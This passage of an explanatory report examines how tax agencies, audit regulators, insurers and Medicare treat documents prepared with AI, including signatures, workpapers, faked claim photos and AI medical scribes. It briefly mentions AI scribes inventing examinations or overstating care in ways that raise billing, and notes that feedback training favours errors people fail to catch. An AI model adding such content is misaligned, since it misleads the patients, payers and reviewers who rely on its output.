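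ETAAC also wants criminal penalties for preparers who willfully leave their names off returns, and it wants the IRS to let states and tax companies verify PTINs in real time once a similar system for firms' e-file numbers is working. For now, the only easy way to check a PTIN is to ask the person who gave it, who may have stolen it or made it up. The committee's members include tax professionals and software experts, whose businesses compete with unlicensed preparers, so they have an interest in tighter rules. But the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, also cites numerous studies finding that preparers without credentials routinely produce inaccurate returns.

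One proposal aimed at social media schemes would have the IRS group large numbers of clearly abusive claims and adjust them in a standard way, without examining each return in full. The approach could matter for AI because a faulty product might repeat one mistake on thousands of returns, and those errors would be easier to find together than the scattered errors of thousands of individuals. But the committee designed the process for abusive claims about withholding and credits. Tara would deserve a chance to explain herself before the IRS treated her as part of a scheme.

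The recommendations on AI concern the IRS's own use of it. The committee supports better fraud filters and wants a public web page that lists every use of AI in the agency and how the agency addresses the risks. Where AI helps select returns for audit, the page should explain what human reviewers do and how a taxpayer can challenge the result. The IRS has told its staff not to use generative AI to make binding determinations, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

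### Nebraska asks for stronger signatures on ten documents

Federal e-filing uses much the same signature for a simple return as for a complicated one, but Nebraska's tax agency varies its signature rules by document. Under a ruling of 6 November 2026, it will accept almost any handwritten or digital mark on most forms that do not go through a separate filing system, as long as the signer apparently meant it as a signature and there are no signs of fraud.

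Nebraska requires ten types of document to carry either a handwritten signature or a digital one backed by an approved certification authority, a body that certifies who holds a cryptographic key. They include powers of attorney, requests for copies of returns, agreements to extend the state's deadline to act, and settlement stipulations. According to Newsroom America's *Nebraska Revenue Ruling Sets Signature Rules for Tax Filings* (2026), the agency set this requirement because these documents release confidential information, extend that deadline or form part of an ongoing dispute.

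The previous ruling, from 2020, had only three exceptions and required handwritten signatures for all of them. The Nebraska Department of Revenue's *Signature Requirements* cited the severe penalties for disclosing tax information without permission. The new ruling protects more documents but gives signers a digital alternative to handwriting.

An ordinary return is not among the ten, even though a false one can cost the state money. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm that is hard to reverse. Nebraska can bill Tara for a wrong deduction, but it can't undo the disclosure of her tax file to a stranger. An AI agent that typed her name on a routine form might satisfy the general rule if she had approved the filing, but it would need her cryptographic key to sign a power of attorney digitally.

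The handwritten option is easier to get around. Nebraska accepts faxed and securely transmitted copies and does not ask for the original, so a convincing image of Tara's signature might pass. The state could have required digital signatures on all ten documents, but that would have excluded people who have no certificate.

The Minnesota Department of Revenue accepts handwritten, electronic and digital signatures on every document that requires a signature, and it counts a typed name as an electronic signature. A power of attorney that must be signed in ink or with a certified key in Nebraska can apparently be signed with just a typed name in Minnesota.

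## What must auditors show for work done by AI?

An auditor's report on a company is hard to check because the auditor is giving an opinion on the accounts and claiming to have done enough work to support it. Audit regulators therefore require a record of the work. In the United States, the record must show another auditor what the team did, who did it and why the conclusion follows. The rule makes no exception for work done by software, but the regulator has not yet explained how firms should apply it to an AI agent.

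### Workpapers and their readers

Public companies in the United States file annual financial statements with an auditor's report. The audit firm signs the report, and a separate filing names the engagement partner, who is in charge of the audit. Investors read the report but not the record of the work behind it, which is called audit documentation, or workpapers. This record includes test results, correspondence and memos on difficult judgments.

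Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee these audits. The PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, lists the people likely to read workpapers. Supervisors read them to decide whether the evidence supports the team's conclusions, and inspectors may read them later to judge the quality of the audit. Next year's team or a firm that takes over the client may also use them. Few of these readers watched the work, so they can't easily tell an undocumented test from one that never happened.

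The workpapers must contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. They must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The team must keep any significant information that contradicts its final view. An oral explanation alone does not make up for missing documentation.

The standard defines an experienced auditor as someone who reasonably understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. This person need not know anything about machine learning, but must be able to follow what an AI system did and why the team relied on it. A firm therefore probably can't satisfy the test by filing the developer's technical papers.

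### Fourteen days to close the file

The engagement partner and the other supervisors must finish reviewing the workpapers before the firm releases its report. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45. For a report released on 26 February 2027, it must close the file by 12 March. After that, the firm can't delete anything. It can add material, but each addition must carry a date, a reason and the name of the person who prepared it.

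The shorter deadline already applies to firms that audit more than 100 public companies. For other firms, it applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so many smaller firms will first have to meet it in early 2027, when they finish their 2026 audits. Some other amendments to the standard take effect on 15 December 2026, but they do not change the deadline.

The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) gives the PCAOB's two main reasons for the change. A shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter workpapers improperly, and it lets inspectors start sooner. AI somewhat weakens the first reason, because inventing a convincing record of a test used to take hours and a language model can now do it in minutes. Two weeks is therefore plenty of time for a dishonest team. A log that the software creates as it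 runs would be better evidence, provided the team can't edit it.

### An AI agent matches invoices

Audit firms in Britain already use AI to match supporting documents to samples, according to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator. Suppose an American firm goes further and uses an AI agent to check every sale in a furniture maker's ledger.

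The ledger lists 40,000 sales worth $80 million. For each one, the agent looks for an invoice and a delivery record and compares the customer, amount and date. It matches 39,600 and flags 400. Priya, a junior auditor, investigates the 400. She finds innocent explanations for 380, such as orders delivered in two parts. The company had recorded the other 20, worth $600,000, in December, although the furniture left the warehouse in January. The company corrects them.

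The team would need to show at least the following in the file:

- Completeness of the data: the 40,000 entries add up to the sales figure in the financial statements. Without this check, the agent might have worked from an export that left out a month.
- The selection: the agent tested every entry, so the team can describe the whole group without listing each invoice. It should also record what counted as a match. If the agent accepted any delivery within 30 days of the recorded sale, it would have passed the 20 December sales.
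- The exceptions: what Priya did about the 400 flagged entries and why she thought 380 were harmless. She also has to consider the other 20 together, since they could result from one clerk's habit or from an attempt to reach a sales target.
- The people: who did the work, who reviewed it and when.
- The reasoning: why the matches support the conclusion that the recorded sales took place, and what they leave open.

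An AI agent that checks ledger entries against invoices can't find a sale that nobody entered in the ledger, so the audit team needs another test for missing sales. A match also doesn't show that an invoice is genuine, because a fabricated invoice can agree with a fabricated ledger entry. In November 2025, George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, warned in remarks published as *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency* that employees can now make fake receipts in seconds by typing instructions to a chatbot. He quoted an executive at an expenses software company who tells customers, "Do not trust your eyes."

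Testing everything can still be much better than testing a sample. Suppose the ledger also contains 20 invented sales. A person who checks 60 entries at random has about a 3% chance of picking any of them. An agent that checks all 40,000 and misses one bad entry in ten would flag about 18. But that assumes its mistakes are independent. If the invoices for all 20 sales use a layout that the agent misreads, it could miss every one.

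Priya learns little about mistakes among the 39,600 matches from her work on the 400 exceptions. If she rechecked 100 of those matches at random and found no errors, she could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%, so more than 1,100 matches could still be wrong. The firm could learn more by planting false sales in a copy of the data and counting how many the agent catches, but it would have to document that test too.

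### Who performed the work?

AS 1215 requires the file to show "who performed the work", which was easy when a junior auditor compared the invoices and initialled a schedule. Here Priya typed an instruction and the agent made 40,000 comparisons overnight. A reader may think Priya looked at the invoices if the file names only her, but if it names only the agent, nobody appears to be responsible for the test.

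The PCAOB's standard does not address whether Priya or the agent performed the procedure. The sensible reading is that Priya did, because she chose to run the agent and decided what its results meant. She would then have to identify the agent as a tool she used, and somebody else would have to review her work. If the firm treated the agent as the performer and Priya as its reviewer, the firm could claim that the work had been done and reviewed when only one junior employee had been involved.

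A second AI system can't take a human reviewer's place. The FRC suggests having one language model review another's work, which may well catch errors, but AS 1215 requires the audit file to identify the "person or persons" who reviewed the work.

The file must also remain useful for the seven years that firms have to keep it. By 2033 the vendor may have withdrawn the agent's model, and even an available model may give a different answer when someone repeats the question, as Copilot did for the court in *Weber*. An inspector may therefore be unable to repeat the agent's work the way she could add up a column again, so the team should save the agent's instructions, version, settings and results, including the matches.

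The engagement partner must supervise and review all of this with due professional care. She can't read 40,000 comparisons and isn't expected to. She can ask whether the matching rule made sense for this client, how the firm tested the agent, and whether Priya's explanations of the exceptions are convincing. She will mostly depend on specialists elsewhere in the firm to judge the quality of the agent itself. Researchers have tested whether people in her position tend to trust software too readily.

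### The PCAOB's unfinished guidance

Firms told PCAOB staff in 2024 that they mainly used generative AI for administration and research, such as drafting memos and summarising accounting policies. Most thought existing standards did not prevent them from adopting it. The PCAOB has never formally confirmed that view, according to Svetlana Gadzhieva, an accountant writing for CalCPA, the California accountants' society.

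Also in 2024, the board amended two standards to cover tests that use software to analyse electronic data. The amendments apply in full to audits of 2026 accounts. Auditors must evaluate whether the information they use is relevant and reliable, and investigate the items the software identifies. These duties cover Priya's 400 exceptions, but the board said the amendments were not specifically about AI or how firms govern it. In late 2025, its staff added examples of how to judge the reliability of electronic information.

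Botic, speaking for himself in his November 2025 remarks, said the PCAOB must not "take a wait and see approach" to AI. He preferred "human-in-the-lead" to "human-in-the-loop", and feared that AI could weaken auditors' critical thinking. A week later another board member, Christina Ho, said the regulator had fallen behind, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

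Since then, the board has mostly consulted. Under a new chair, Jim Logothetis, it asked for comments on its priorities in March 2026, and in June it created a process through which firms can ask for guidance (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*). In its *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (PCAOB, 2026), published in July, the board promised only to assess whether firms need more guidance on AI. Logothetis thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

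By November the plan was firmer. On the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page, the staff lists guidance on companies' and auditors' use of what it now calls "super intelligence", but gives no publication date. The staff is also researching how new technology affects audits and whether any existing standards need targeted amendments.

Auditors of private companies follow different standards, from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), but face a similar documentation test. In October 2026 the institute issued a practice aid on AI, which Bacudo (2026) describes in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*. The aid advises auditors to find out early how far a client relies on AI in its financial reporting. If the furniture maker used its own AI system to create the ledger entries, for instance, Priya's team would also have to consider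 how that system might fail.

### What British firms keep, and where

The FRC has given firms much more detail. In June 2025 it published the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), which separates what a firm should record once, at its head office, from what belongs in the file for each audit. The central record covers how the firm developed or bought the tool, how it tested it, when staff may use it and how far they can understand its results. (The web version carries a notice that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human verified the conversion.)

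For the furniture audit, the file itself would hold a short description of the agent, its version number, Priya's instructions and the data she gave it. It would also explain why the agent suited this client, how the team knew the data were complete, and how the team used the results. If the firm's software blocks old versions, the team can leave out the version number. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the documentation the firm can keep centrally. A team that checks every AI output against its source may need to record less about the tool, and tools that only draft workpapers may not need to be mentioned.

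One of the FRC's invented examples shows why auditors should examine exceptions carefully. An AI tool flags some journal entries because their values are unusual for their description. The team finds that the values are correct, which suggests that the unflagged entries with the same description may be the unusual ones. It checks those too and finds that they were described wrongly. The transactions were genuine, but a team that only cleared the flagged entries would have missed the wrong descriptions.

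The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) followed in March. According to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, it was the first such guidance from any audit regulator and left the accountability of firms and individual auditors unchanged. It covers three risks: a tool may produce a bad result, an auditor may misuse a good one, and a firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the tool and the auditor perform well. Under the guidance, firms using AI agents should decide when a person must review the work or authorise the next step.

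Two examples in the guidance involve very different amounts of human review. In the first, a language model summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor must still read the minutes herself. In the second, a model searches every sales contract for signs of risk, another component turns these into scores, and the auditor tests only the contracts that score above a threshold. She checks that the overall result fits what she knows about the company. Nobody reviews the classifications one by one, but a person helps with cases the model flags as uncertain.

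The second example resembles the invoice agent, because most of that agent's 39,600 matches also go unread. The FRC accepts that an auditor may tolerate more errors from a tool if the procedure as a whole reduces the risk of a wrong audit opinion more than the alternatives would. That is reasonable, and the sampling arithmetic above supports it. But the approach depends heavily on testing the tool before use, and the results are a good guide only if the client's contracts resemble the ones tested. Asking the model to refer difficult cases is a weaker safeguard, since the guidance warns that language models can sound confident when they are wrong.

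Large British firms also knew less about their tools than this approach requires. In 2025 the FRC found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality, according to caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025).

### Would more explicit rules help?

Gadzhieva reports that PCAOB inspectors have found deficiencies at firms that used AI to look for anomalies when testing journal entries. The firms had not documented how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they evaluated false alarms. She says the missing documentation is a deficiency even if the AI got the right answer. She gives no count and names no firms, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. The PCAOB does not appear to have brought an enforcement case in which an auditor's use of AI was the central issue.

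Many in the profession want the PCAOB to spell out what it expects. The 71 comment letters it received in 2026 included calls for clear guidance on the practical use of AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030*. Ho had asked for principles on model validation, documentation and quality control. The PCAOB's technology working group has recommended a standard classification of audit documentation. In a report dated May 2024, the group urged the PCAOB to issue guidance and give auditors room to experiment, but the PCAOB did not release it until September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025).

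MindBridge, which sells software that scores transactions for risk, complains more specifically that the 2024 amendments do not settle how auditors should choose which items to investigate when software scores every one, or what a low score proves about the rest. MindBridge would gain from an answer that favoured its product, but the amendments do leave these questions open. In the furniture audit, nobody knows whether an inspector would treat the agent's 39,600 matches as evidence that those sales took place or only as a way of choosing the 400 to examine. If the matches count only as a way of choosing, the team may have very little evidence about most of the company's sales.

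The case for leaving the standards alone is that their test, whether an experienced auditor can follow the work, already applies whether a person, a spreadsheet or an AI agent did it. Rules written for the AI systems of 2024 would already look dated. The FRC takes roughly this position, since it still judges firms only against its existing standards and warns that too much documentation takes time away from better uses. According to Gadzhieva, a PCAOB board member has worried that inspectors might "turn over every rock" in a model's documentation and make AI harder to defend than manual sampling.

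Inspectors have good reason to ask for the agent's error rate, even though no inspector would have asked for Priya's if she had compared the 60 invoices by eye. A flaw in the agent could affect every client on which the firm uses it, while Priya's mistakes affect a few audits. That also suggests documenting the agent's tests once, centrally, rather than in hundreds of files. AS 1215 already lets firms keep some records centrally, such as those on staff training, but doesn't mention software.

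The PCAOB could therefore deal with most of the complaints through staff guidance, without a new standard. It would need to say what an unflagged item proves, whom to name as the performer, and which records about a tool can stay at head office. Explicit permission to use AI would add little, since nothing in AS 1215 forbids it. A standard form might make matters worse if teams ticked its boxes without thinking. The result could be as uninformative as writing "AI tool was used", which Gadzhieva notes does not satisfy the AICPA's documentation standard.

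The PCAOB plans to concentrate its inspections on firms' quality control systems, supported by reviews of individual audits. A new standard for those systems, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. Under amendments that the PCAOB (2026) adopted in September, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit must look for it in others only if the deficiency could have left the auditors with too little evidence or led them to a wrong overall conclusion. The firm would have to check its other audits if an agent had passed invented sales, but probably not if a version number were missing.

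## How do insurers treat claims prepared with AI?

Unlike auditors, who follow a regulator's standards, insurers write most of their own acceptance rules and put them in the policy. A claimant who breaks one of these rules can lose money the insurer would otherwise owe her. American state law limits this power by requiring insurers to investigate claims reasonably, and in most states a claimant can sue an insurer that refuses to pay without good reason. AI has made damage photographs easy to fake, and when insurers check more closely for fakes, they also delay some honest claimants.

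### What the policy requires after a loss

Insurance Services Office's *Homeowners 3 Special Form* (2010), a standard form that many American home insurers use or copy closely, lists a policyholder's duties after a loss. She must report the loss promptly, protect the property from further damage, cooperate with the investigation and prepare an inventory of damaged belongings with receipts attached. As often as the insurer reasonably requires, she must also show the damage, hand over records and answer questions under oath.

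If the insurer asks for a proof of loss, the policyholder has 60 days to send a signed, sworn statement covering the cause of the loss, the repair estimates, the damaged belongings and any other insurance, to the best of her "knowledge and belief". PropertyCasualty360's *Homeowners HO 00 03 03 22 Revisions* (2022) shows the same wording in a newer edition of the form. The form lets a representative carry out these duties. They don't depend on who or what drafts the paperwork, so the policyholder can have a chatbot write the inventory but still has to swear to it.

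Under this form, the insurer can refuse to pay over a missing document only if the failure to provide it harmed the insurer's position. Federal flood insurance is stricter. The policyholder must send a signed and sworn proof of loss within 60 days of the flood, whether or not anyone asks for it, according to *Section VII. General Conditions*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The adjuster who assesses the damage for the insurer may help complete the proof, but the policyholder is still responsible for submitting it, according to FEMA's *Adjustment Standards and Requirements*. Rivkin Radler's *Insured's Failure to Sign and Swear to a Proof of Loss* (2013) describes a federal appeals court ruling that a homeowner who sent his proof on time, but neither signed nor swore to it, could not collect on his claim. FEMA sometimes extends the deadline, but otherwise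 nobody can fix a missed one, according to Butler Snow's *Flood Claims Under the SFIP*.

A flood victim could therefore lose her claim by leaving her proof of loss to an AI agent. Sadler's *Revised form of the Proof of Loss* explains that FEMA revised one of its proof-of-loss forms so that a declaration under section 1746 meets the oath requirement. Tara Black's agent ticked a perjury box based on the same statute when it applied for federal aid. If a court decided that an agent can't make this declaration for its user, a homeowner who left the form to her agent would have sent an unsworn proof and might not have time to send another.

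### A burst pipe in Tara's kitchen

Suppose a pipe bursts and ruins part of Tara's kitchen floor. Repairs will cost $1,800. She reports the loss through her insurer's app, describes what happened, and uploads four photographs and a contractor's estimate.

AI may have shaped every part of a property claim. The policyholder's phone may have sharpened the photographs automatically, a chatbot may have written the description, and the contractor may have used another chatbot to turn his notes into an estimate. The insurer receives finished files and usually can't tell which parts AI produced.

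The insurer's software checks that the policy was in force and covers burst pipes, compares the claim with the claimant's earlier ones and looks for signs of fraud. It then pays the claim or passes it to an adjuster. In 2016 the American insurer Lemonade paid for a stolen coat in three seconds, after its software had run 18 anti-fraud algorithms. The travel insurer Allianz Partners has used AI to cut processing from days to minutes, with people still overseeing the work, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. The homeowners form requires a sworn proof only on request, so an insurer can pay a small claim on photographs and statements that nobody has sworn to.

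A small claim is also exempt from a later check. On a larger building claim, the standard form lets the insurer pay only the depreciated value until the owner has completed the repairs. This condition does not apply if the repairs cost less than $2,500 and less than 5% of the building's insured amount, so Tara could collect the full $1,800, less her deductible, without ever repairing the floor. The exemption saves honest people trouble, but it also means that nobody may ever compare a faked photograph of a small leak with the real floor.

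If the damage came to $30,000, the insurer would probably send an adjuster, ask for a proof of loss and perhaps question Tara under oath. If Tara and the insurer disagreed about the amount, either could demand an appraisal. Each would pick an appraiser, and an umpire would settle any difference between the two appraisers.

### Honest errors, padded claims and invented losses

The standard form denies coverage to everyone insured under the policy if any one of them intentionally misrepresented a material fact, engaged in fraudulent conduct or "made false statements" about the insurance. US courts generally require a knowing lie about something material, although "made false statements", read literally, includes innocent mistakes. In *Fine v. Bellefonte Underwriters* (1984), a federal appeals court held that a false statement is material if it concerns a subject relevant to the insurer's investigation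 at the time, even if the truth turns out not to affect the claim.

If a claimant has a chatbot turn her notes into clear English and every fact is right, the insurer has no grounds to object, any more than it would if her niece had typed the letter.

Suppose instead that the chatbot describes her laminate floor as solid oak, which adds $900 to the claim, and she doesn't notice. The statement is false, and material because it changes the payment, but she did not mean to deceive. The insurer should pay for laminate and would normally have no right to void the policy. Her chat history would help her if it shows that she typed "laminate". If she noticed the mistake and left it in, she would be knowingly making a false claim. Signing without reading is also risky, especially in England, where a person commits fraud by making a false statement without caring whether it is true.

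The trade press has started to worry about such mistakes. Insurance Times' *How should the industry adapt to AI written insured submissions* discusses customers whose AI-written claims contain unintended inaccuracies. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, calls on insurers and technology companies to act. Claimants who believed what they submitted are not legally fraudsters, but an insurer that sees only the false statement may struggle to tell them from liars.

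If there was no leak and Tara generated the photographs, she clearly intended to deceive the insurer about a material fact, and it owes her nothing. Many states make it a crime to lie to an insurer and require insurers to report fraud, according to the law firm Debevoise's analysis, *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026).

A claim is difficult to handle when a leak is real but an edited photograph makes the damage look twice as bad. The policy may allow the insurer to refuse the whole claim, including the $1,800 it would have owed for the real damage. But the insurer would have to prove deliberate deception, and a claimant with a genuine loss could accuse it of overreaching. Debevoise reports that insurers therefore often pay the undisputed part when the proof of deception is weak and deny the whole claim when it is strong. The British insurer Aviva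 (2026) describes a stricter approach to home insurance, rejecting entire claims once it uncovers exaggeration.

English law also lets an insurer refuse an entire claim that was fraudulently exaggerated, but some lies that don't inflate a claim do not defeat it. In *Versloot Dredging* (2016), a shipowner claiming for a flooded engine room invented a story about the crew ignoring an alarm. The Supreme Court made the insurers pay because they would have owed the money whatever the crew had done. On that reasoning, an English homeowner who lost her real photographs of the damage and generated a faithful replacement might still be paid. An American homeowner would be at greater risk of losing her claim, because a fake picture of the damage is plainly relevant to the insurer's investigation.

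### What the fraud figures measure

The most detailed figures on AI and claims come from Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026). Verisk sells fraud-detection services to insurers, so it benefits if they are worried about fraud. The surveys it commissioned were carried out in December 2025 and January 2026 and covered 1,000 US consumers who own a smartphone, computer or tablet and 300 US claims professionals at manager level or above. The professionals worked in property and casualty insurance, life insurance, reinsurance and claims administration.

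Most of the professionals (58%) were very confident that they could detect edits to real photographs or videos, but only 32% were as confident about deepfakes. Two-thirds also thought that fraud using digital media goes undetected often or very often, so their confidence may be misplaced. Forty-five percent expected claimants to face stricter documentation or proof-of-loss requirements in the next three to five years.

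Almost all respondents (99%) had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, but this figure doesn't measure how often they did. A manager who saw one altered receipt among 50,000 claims would count the same as one who sees them daily.

The consumer answers are more useful because they show how poorly people understand which edits are allowed. Of the consumers, 36% said they would be at least somewhat likely to make a small edit that broke the insurer's rules. Adjusting brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see was acceptable to 52%, and creating a photograph of damage that never happened was acceptable to 13%. Among the professionals, 53% believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter photographs or documents don't realise that this may be fraud. If they are right, a plain warning beside the upload button could prevent some false claims more cheaply than software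 could detect them.

Figures from sources that don't sell fraud detection don't show how much fraud involves AI. The Association of British Insurers, a trade body, counted £1.16 billion of detected fraudulent claims in 2024. Insurance Times puts the number of claims at 98,400, while Insurance News puts it at just over 96,500. Both report a 12% rise in the number of claims, but their total value rose by only 2%, so the average detected fraud got smaller. Exaggerated losses accounted for £466 million. This pattern is consistent with ordinary customers finding it easier to pad claims, but also with insurers getting better at detecting small frauds.

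Aviva found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, including those at its newly acquired Direct Line brands. It says a growing number of claims, particularly in motor insurance, are supported by AI-generated images, but it doesn't say how many. Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how many faked photographs insurers receive, or of how often their detectors flag genuine ones.

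### What detection costs honest claimants

Insurers can ask for better evidence without changing their policies, since the standard policy already entitles them to see the damage and request records. Debevoise suggests asking for original files rather than copies, and for photographs from several angles with an object in the frame to show scale. An adjuster can also hold a live video call and tell the claimant where to point the camera. Insurers could give weight to provenance records, which show an image's origin and edits, but these records can't establish whether an edit was dishonest.

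Live video guards against most faked photographs, but only while the damage is still there. The policy requires Tara to protect her home from further damage, so she may have torn out the wet floor before anyone calls. Her original photographs could then be the best evidence she has.

Detection software is quicker, and 65% of the professionals in Verisk's survey said their companies used tools from outside vendors. But 38% complained that such tools miss too many fakes, and 35% that they raise too many false alarms. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims with photographs, of which 200 show faked damage. If its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine claims, it will flag 180 fake claims and 490 genuine ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged claims will be genuine.

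The insurer can still save money. If it sends an adjuster to check all 670 flagged claims at $200 a visit, it spends $134,000, and if the 180 fakes are worth an average of $3,000 each, it saves $540,000. The 490 honest claimants wait longer and get nothing for it. In the Verisk survey, 36% of consumers said a top concern was having a legitimate claim denied because it was wrongly flagged. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that Sarah Durkin, an experienced British investigator, has a similar worry.

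If the insurer skipped the visits and refused every flagged claim, it would probably break the law. Most states have adopted some version of a model act that forbids insurers to refuse payment without a reasonable investigation or to delay a decision unreasonably after receiving a proof of loss. California normally allows them 40 days to decide. An insurer that denies a claim in bad faith may owe the claimant more than the policy amount. Under a test that Wisconsin's Supreme Court set out in *Anderson v. Continental Insurance* (1978), the claimant must show that the insurer had no reasonable basis for its denial and knew this or recklessly ignored it.

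A detector's score is a good reason to send an adjuster but a poor reason, on its own, to refuse payment, particularly if the insurer doesn't know the tool's error rate. An insurer that investigates properly but wrongly denies a claim has not necessarily acted in bad faith, so an honest claimant may be able to sue only for the original sum. Claimants with federal flood policies have even less protection, because courts generally hold that federal law bars them from bringing state bad-faith suits.

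### Clinical notes drafted by AI

In a health claim, the clinician usually vouches for the facts. When a doctor bills for a visit, her note in the medical record has to show that the visit took place and justified the charge. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to the visit and drafts the note. *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist* (Andrews, 2026) describes a check-up in Pennsylvania at which the doctor let the software take notes and showed the patient its summary at the end.

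Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays most claims without reading the notes. Its contractors may review any claim but have too many to review them all, according to *Chapter 3 Revisions* (2024), an update to the review manual of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. Software pays some claims automatically, denies others and holds the rest for a trained reviewer. A contractor generally examines 20 to 40 claims before committing much effort to a suspected billing problem.

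A reviewer who asks for the note will look for the clinician's signature. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) defines a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", and warns that Medicare may deny the claim if the note fails the signature rules. A doctor who forgot to sign a note can send an attestation later, but an attestation can't fix an unsigned order, such as a request for a test. ICD10monitor's *The Case of the Missing Signature* argues that parts of this guidance, including its refusal of late signatures, lack legal authority.

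CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter for September 4, 2025* (2025) announced that the agency had added AI to its guidance on Medicare signatures. Clinicians must sign any record that AI or dictation software transcribed, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*. The same rule already applied to human scribes. The scribe need not sign, and the 2024 guidance did not require the doctor to record who had transcribed the entry. The doctor's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care, according to the contractor CGS Medicare (2012). An AI scribe is therefore "invisible" to payers, according to *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, a guide from UTHealth Houston's compliance office.

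UTHealth Houston lists invented content, examinations that nobody performed and overstated medical decision-making among the risks of AI scribes, and the last two can raise the price of a visit. Treating the software as a scribe makes sense if it only writes down what it hears, but software that makes such additions is more like a medical student who writes up the visit. Medicare lets a doctor rely on a student's note if she reviews and verifies it. Applying that wording to AI scribes would make the doctor's duty clearer, although auditors would still see only a signature. They may learn more from the software's records, which can show that a doctor signed a note very soon after it appeared.

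### When software refuses the claim

Regulators also restrict payers' use of automated tools, mainly out of concern about denials. Under CMS's review manual, a Medicare contractor may use screening tools to find suspicious claims but may not deny payment just because a claim fails one of a tool's criteria; a reviewer must decide the claim individually. The manual also permits automatic denials under coded payment rules, so a human need not decide every claim.

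California goes further for private health insurance. Since January 2025, an insurer's software may approve a treatment on its own, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse one as not medically necessary. The difference is sensible because a mistaken refusal may leave a patient without care, whereas the insurer loses money if it wrongly approves a treatment.

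Property insurers usually have only a general duty to investigate claims. State regulators hold them responsible for complying with insurance law whatever tools they use, and as of March 2026 regulators in 12 states were piloting a method for evaluating insurers' AI systems, according to PYMNTS. Tara must swear to her proof of loss if her insurer asks, even if a chatbot wrote it, but if the insurer rejects her photographs, it usually doesn't have to name a person who looked at them.

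Requiring a professional to make the decision does not guarantee that they give it much thought. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor could not have read a patient's records in that time, just as a clinician who signs an AI scribe's note in a second or two can't have read it.

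## Does a human signature still show that someone checked?

Most of the acceptance rules described so far require a signature, from which the institution infers that the signer checked the document. That inference is sound if signers can spot errors, have time to look for them, and have more to lose by skipping the check than by doing it. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers miss many AI errors even when they feel confident. When documents arrive in bulk, signers can also have less to lose by signing them unread than by checking them.

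### Can signers spot the errors?

Programming is a good place to test reviewers, because researchers can plant a defect and know whether anyone fixed it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people small programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

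Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than the rest.

Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Lawyers may react similarly. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often.

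*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but physicians often gave up correct answers when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none of the sources supported the AI.

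That is a small sample, but it should worry lawyers, since nearly every legal claim in a brief comes with a citation. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says the AI tools in two leading legal databases often cite real cases that do not support the point they are cited for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a reason to expect such errors. Training on human feedback rewards output that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be the kind that people miss.

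Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

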